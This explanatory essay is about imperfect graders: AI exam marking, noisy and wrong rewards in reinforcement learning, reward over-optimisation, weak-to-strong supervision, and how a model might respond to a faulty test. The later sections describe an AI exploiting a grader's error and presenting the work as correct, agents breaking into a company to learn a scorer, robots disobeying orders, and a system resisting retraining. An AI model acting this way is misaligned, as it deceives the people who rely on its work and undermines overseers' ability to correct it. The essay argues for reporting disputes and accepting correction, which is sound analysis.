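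In the final selection camp, the AI gave its five highest scores to the same five students the examiners had chosen for the national team. Each student had taken five exams, so errors on individual parts had many chances to cancel out. Rankings from the single exam at the earlier stage were less stable. The AI's top ten included only three of the official top ten in the first round and seven in the second.

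These results don't show which mark was right on the roughly 2,100 parts where the marks still differed. Pathak and colleagues report them as disagreements with the official score, which is the right description until someone examines them. They recommend using AI as a second reader under an examiner's control. An exam board could, for instance, send a fresh examiner the parts where the marks differ by more than one point, about 500 here, and a random sample of the others. The fresh examiner shouldn't know either mark.

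### When to keep the disagreement

Careful reviewers sometimes still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Forcing a single label on such an item discards information, so it may be better to record the proportion of reviewers who chose each answer.

A split vote alone doesn't show that an item lacks one indisputable answer. In one part of the study by Yeadon and colleagues, three people marked 1,151 physics answers. All three agreed on 76.7%, two agreed on 20.5%, and all three differed on 2.8%. The splits could reflect real disagreement about what deserves a mark, but ordinary mistakes would look similar. Three markers who were each right 90% of the time on two-option questions, with independent errors, would be unanimous only 73% of the time, even if every question had one indisputable answer.

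The team can test whether a split among reviewers is noise or real disagreement by clarifying the criterion and asking the same reviewers again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. If individual reviewers change their answers, the split is mostly noise, and more ratings or better instructions should reduce it. If they each give the same answer as before, the disagreement is probably real. Real disagreement is more likely over which of two replies is more helpful or tactful than over whether a sum is correct.

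Suppose seven of ten reviewers consistently prefer reply A and three prefer reply B. If the benchmark records only "A", a judge that gives A a probability of 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one that gives 70% gets 0.09. The judge that is wrong about how people will react then gets the better score. If the benchmark instead scores each judge against all ten reviewers' answers, the 70% judge averages 0.21 and the overconfident one averages 0.30.

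Recording a split between reviewers as a proportion would be misleading when one reviewer has found something the others missed. If four engineers approve a test and the fifth shows that it rejects a working program, the test is broken and shouldn't be recorded as "80% sound". Reviewers should therefore answer independently, then see each other's reasons and have a chance to change their answers before anyone records the split as real disagreement.

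An exam board or a competition may still need one official mark. It can use the majority or the average and keep the individual marks on file. A benchmark has more freedom. It can report accuracy on items with one right answer and, separately, Brier scores on items where reviewers really disagree.

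## Training and acting under a grader that may be wrong

A wrong label in training changes the model itself, whereas one in a benchmark only makes the model's score wrong. During training, developers adjust the model to make the answers its grader approved more likely. If the grader approves 41 where the right answer is 42, the model will tend to give the answer 41 afterwards, including to people who have never seen the answer key.

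### How a reward changes what a model says

Developers often train models for mathematics and programming using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer against a key or a set of tests. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of GRPO, a popular version of this method, in four steps. Suppose a model answers 42 three-quarters of the time and 41 otherwise, and the key wrongly lists 41.

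1. Sample several answers to the same question. Out of eight, six will typically say 42 and two will say 41.
2. Score them. Each 41 gets 1 and each 42 gets 0.
3. Subtract the group's average, 0.25, and divide by its standard deviation, 0.43. Each 41 now has +1.73 and each 42 has −0.58.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with positive numbers become more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely.

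In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, which has one right and one wrong answer, each round changes the log-odds of the wrong answer by an average of

step size × *p*(1 − *p*) × (adjusted score of the wrong answer − adjusted score of the right one)

where *p* is the current probability of the wrong answer. Here that is 0.25 × 0.75 × 2.31, or 0.43 times the step size. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than developers would use, the probability of 41 rises from 25% to 34%, then 45%, then 58%. After three rounds, a model that usually got the question right usually gets it wrong.

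If every answer in the group gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A wrong answer key therefore does the most harm on questions where the model already gives the key's wrong answer some of the time.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some graders err at random. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and would often decide differently if it saw the same answer again. Its *Youden's index*, *J*, is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0.

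Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of learning, wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. They tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

They conclude that the accuracy of a better-than-chance grader affects how fast a model learns but not how good it finally becomes. This assumes unlimited training. If we solve their equation for a model that starts with 50% wrong answers, cutting them to 1% takes about three times as many rounds with the grader with a *J* of 0.7 as with a perfect one, and cutting them to 0.1% takes about nine times as many. A developer limited to a fixed number of rounds will therefore end up with a worse model than a perfect grader would have produced.

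Random errors are also fairly easy to correct if you know how common they are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each observed reward with

(reward − share of wrong answers accepted) / *J*

With the same error rates of 10% and 20%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In experiments with these rates, models trained with the correction performed nearly as well as models trained with perfect rewards.

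This doesn't work for a mistake in an answer key. The key marks an answer the same way every time, so the errors never average out, and the formula gives every answer of 41 a score of 1.29 instead of 1. A key that is right on 90% of questions looks like a good grader overall, but on the other 10% its *J* is zero or negative, and more training on those questions does more damage.

### What wrong labels did in experiments

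In 2025, several research groups reported that models learn surprisingly well from bad rewards. Shao and colleagues trained a model on labels that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on 500 math problems came within 5% of the accuracy reached by training on correct labels.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of those "wrong" labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems, and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

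| Training labels | Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong | 1.5% lower than with correct labels |
| 50% wrong, using five methods that might reduce the damage | 3.1% to 7.3% lower than with correct labels |
| All wrong | 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with correct labels |
| Random whole numbers | 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training |

The loss at 10% could be chance on benchmarks this small, but losses grew steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. The cleaned data may still contain some right answers. When Zhu and Kang first checked 20 random labels, 8 were right. If only 16.4% of all the labels had been right, a sample of 20 would include at least 8 right ones about 1% of the time. Any right answers they missed would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

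Training on entirely wrong labels didn't ruin the model, which did slightly better on its first attempt at a problem than it had before training. Being trained on a wrong answer to one problem doesn't teach a model much about how to get others wrong, but some useful habits do carry over, such as putting the final answer in the required box. A model rewarded only for using the box did at least as well as the one trained on wrong labels.

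The random numbers did much more harm. Step 3 of the procedure may be one reason. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match a random key, its adjusted score is +3.9, which pushes the model strongly towards whatever produced the lucky guess.

Real labelling errors were also harmful. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original set than on the corrected set. A correction from the same work as the formula above had worked well on the random errors it was designed for, but it didn't reliably help with these real ones.

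These results fit Rad and colleagues' theory better than they first appear to. The theory concerns one question at a time, and a grader that is good on average across a dataset can still be worse than useless on many of its questions. Before deciding how much noise to tolerate, a developer should therefore find out whether the errors vary from one attempt to the next or recur on particular questions.

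### When a model learns the grader's weakness

The most harmful errors, such as overrating long answers, follow a pattern that a model can use on new questions.

A grader's errors do more damage when more effort goes into getting a high score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a fault that makes the reward model rate them above all the others. The highest-scoring of 10 sampled answers will then have the fault about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 63% of the time.

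Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

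For the method of sampling many answers and keeping the best, they fitted the change in the gold score with the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. By the time *d* reaches 5, all the improvement has gone. Both numbers changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the peak would be for proxies of different sizes.

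The gold model stood in for human judges, so the experiment shows how a proxy's scores diverge from another model's, not from people's judgments. Real training has no gold score, so a developer who watches only the proxy score will see steady progress even after the quality of the answers has peaked. One way to notice the peak is to regularly have human reviewers check a random sample of the model's answers.

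According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The 2026 paper examines how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data, a question it describes as largely left open by earlier work. Its stated goal is to eventually develop accurate laws for this, so developers don't yet have a formula for a safe stopping point.

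### When the student is better than the grader

A model can also end up more accurate than the source of its labels. Burns and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

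1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor). If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.75. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would score 0.

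A large student model can become more accurate than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from earlier training. Suppose an inspector labels photographs of brackets and gets 10% wrong at random. If the student can already recognise a crack, the rule "fail cracked brackets" will fit the labels better than any other simple rule, and applying it consistently would make the student more accurate than the inspector. But if the inspector passes every painted bracket, the student can learn that rule too, and will then repeat the mistake.

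Burns and colleagues therefore looked at how much students imitate their supervisors' errors. They also added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagrees. This improved results on most of their 22 language tasks. The term helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but otherwise it makes the student more confident in its own errors.

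Later work found limits. In image-recognition tests, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling, and steadily less as the supervisor got worse. This is discouraging because the research was motivated by a case where the gap would be very large. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for so long that it starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

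The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Without those assumptions, a large disagreement could equally mean that the student is making the mistakes. Calculating the performance gap recovered also requires correct labels, which people lack in the situations where they would have to rely on weak supervision.

### What a system can do about a grader it thinks is wrong

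Suppose a model is writing a program, and the instructions say that a function should return 42 for a certain input, but the test expects 41. The model has run the calculation several ways and has good reason to think the test is wrong. It has four options, which it can partly combine:

- *Answer truthfully.* It writes a function that returns 42, and fails the test.
- *Report the dispute.* It tells whoever is in charge that the test and the instructions conflict.
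- *Comply.* It returns 41 because the person in charge has decided that the program must pass the test, and says openly that it thinks 42 is right.
- *Exploit the error.* It returns 41 to get the reward and presents the program as correct.

Complying with a faulty grader and exploiting it can produce the same code. The difference is whether the people relying on the program know about the problem. A model can believe one thing and do another without deceiving anyone, like the shift manager who holds a bracket back but logs it as passed.

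Exploitation can go well beyond a single test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Milli and colleagues on obedient robots

Complying is harder to justify if a system's judgment really is better. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a mathematical model of a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it has to infer what that is from the person's orders. In each round, the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it.

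The person sometimes orders the wrong action. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so better actions are more likely, and a larger β means more mistakes. If there are two actions worth 2 and 0, and β is 2, the person orders the better one 73% of the time, and a robot that always obeys takes the better one equally often. A robot that has learned the person's preferences from many earlier orders could choose the better action every time, gaining an average of 0.54 per round over the obedient robot.

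Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. It can do better than the obedient robot only by disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, though it also takes longer to learn from the person's orders.

The proof assumes that the robot correctly models what the person might care about. Suppose she cares about a bracket's strength and twice as much about its lightness, but the robot's model includes only strength. One bracket scores 1 for strength and −1 for lightness, so it is worth −1 to her. Another scores 0 for strength and 1 for lightness, so it is worth 2. She orders the second, but the robot treats her order as a mistake and makes the first, which is worth 3 less to her.

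In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features like this obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. It also checks how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had estimated her preferences from that order alone. With a good model of her preferences, it should almost always have done so. Otherwise, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when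 they weren't.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now. Their model fits disputes about what a grader wants better than disputes about facts. People usually know more than a robot about what they want, so an odd order may show that the robot has misunderstood them. Writing an answer key doesn't give someone a similar advantage in knowing whether a sum is 41 or 42.

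### Why confidence isn't enough

A system's confidence is no substitute for a checked record of its accuracy, even on a plain question of fact. In the earlier example of 1,000 benchmark questions, a model that was right 90% of the time was right in only 32% of its disputes with the answer key, and it could have been 99% confident in every one of those disputes.

A faulty grader can also make a model more confident. When Zhu and Kang trained a model using its own earlier wrong answers as the labels, it earned more than twice the reward it earned with correct labels, because it was already inclined to give those answers. Its answers also lost variety sooner, which they interpret as overconfidence. A system trained this way might sincerely object when someone corrects the answer key.

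Overseers have no reliable way to tell whether a system that disputes its grader's judgment is right, mistaken, or inventing the dispute to avoid correction, because it could make the same argument in all three cases. Suppose a system disputes its grader only when it is very confident, and is right in 95 cases out of 100. If it reports the disputes and waits, people lose some time in the 95 cases where it is right. If it acts alone, nobody reviews the 5 errors, and if it also prevents people from retraining it, nobody can correct them later.

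This is a good argument against acting alone, but a much weaker one against speaking up. Reporting a dispute keeps most of the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience, as long as somebody reads the report in time. When nobody does, as in an emergency, deferring loses that benefit. Developers can reduce the loss by checking a system's past disputes and giving it more discretion on the kinds of question where it has usually been right, though a good record on arithmetic wouldn't justify letting it decide about its own retraining.

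### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* summarises Claude's first aim as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development", and its second as being ethical, which includes honesty. The full document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition), allows Claude to disagree with Anthropic and object through legitimate channels, but not to resist correction.

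OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, the new version has five main values, including honesty and transparency, and faithfulness to human intent. Under it, models should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction and oversight. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier revision, in August, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

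Both companies thus ask their models to be honest and to leave people in control. Neither summary makes an exception to honesty for claims by official bodies, so a model following either document should presumably say so when good evidence contradicts an official figure. The model should still accept correction from the people responsible for it, even if it thinks they are mistaken.

The two companies have approached authority somewhat differently. Anthropic's first aim is to protect oversight itself, and the words "current phase" suggest that the balance could change. OpenAI has ranked instructions by source. Its September 2025 ranking put the company's unchangeable rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines that others can override. A ranking like this determines which instruction to follow, but it doesn't resolve factual disagreements between sources.

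In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that lets a model sometimes treat a tool's output as having implied authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The rule bears on graders because a failed test is a tool's output. If the user wants working software and the test is wrong, changing correct code to satisfy the test wouldn't meet the first condition.

Published rules have less effect if training rewards the opposite behavior. In the faulty-test example, a model that returns 42 and reports the conflict gets 0, while one that silently returns 41 gets 1. Developers could instead send reported conflicts to independent reviewers before updating the model. If passing the test earns 1, a report that the reviewers uphold could earn 1.25, and one that they reject could earn 0. A model that could have passed would then gain by reporting only if its report had more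 than an 80% chance of being upheld. Because the reviewers would be part of the grader, developers would also have to check a sample of upheld reports, in case the model had learned to write reports that merely sound convincing.
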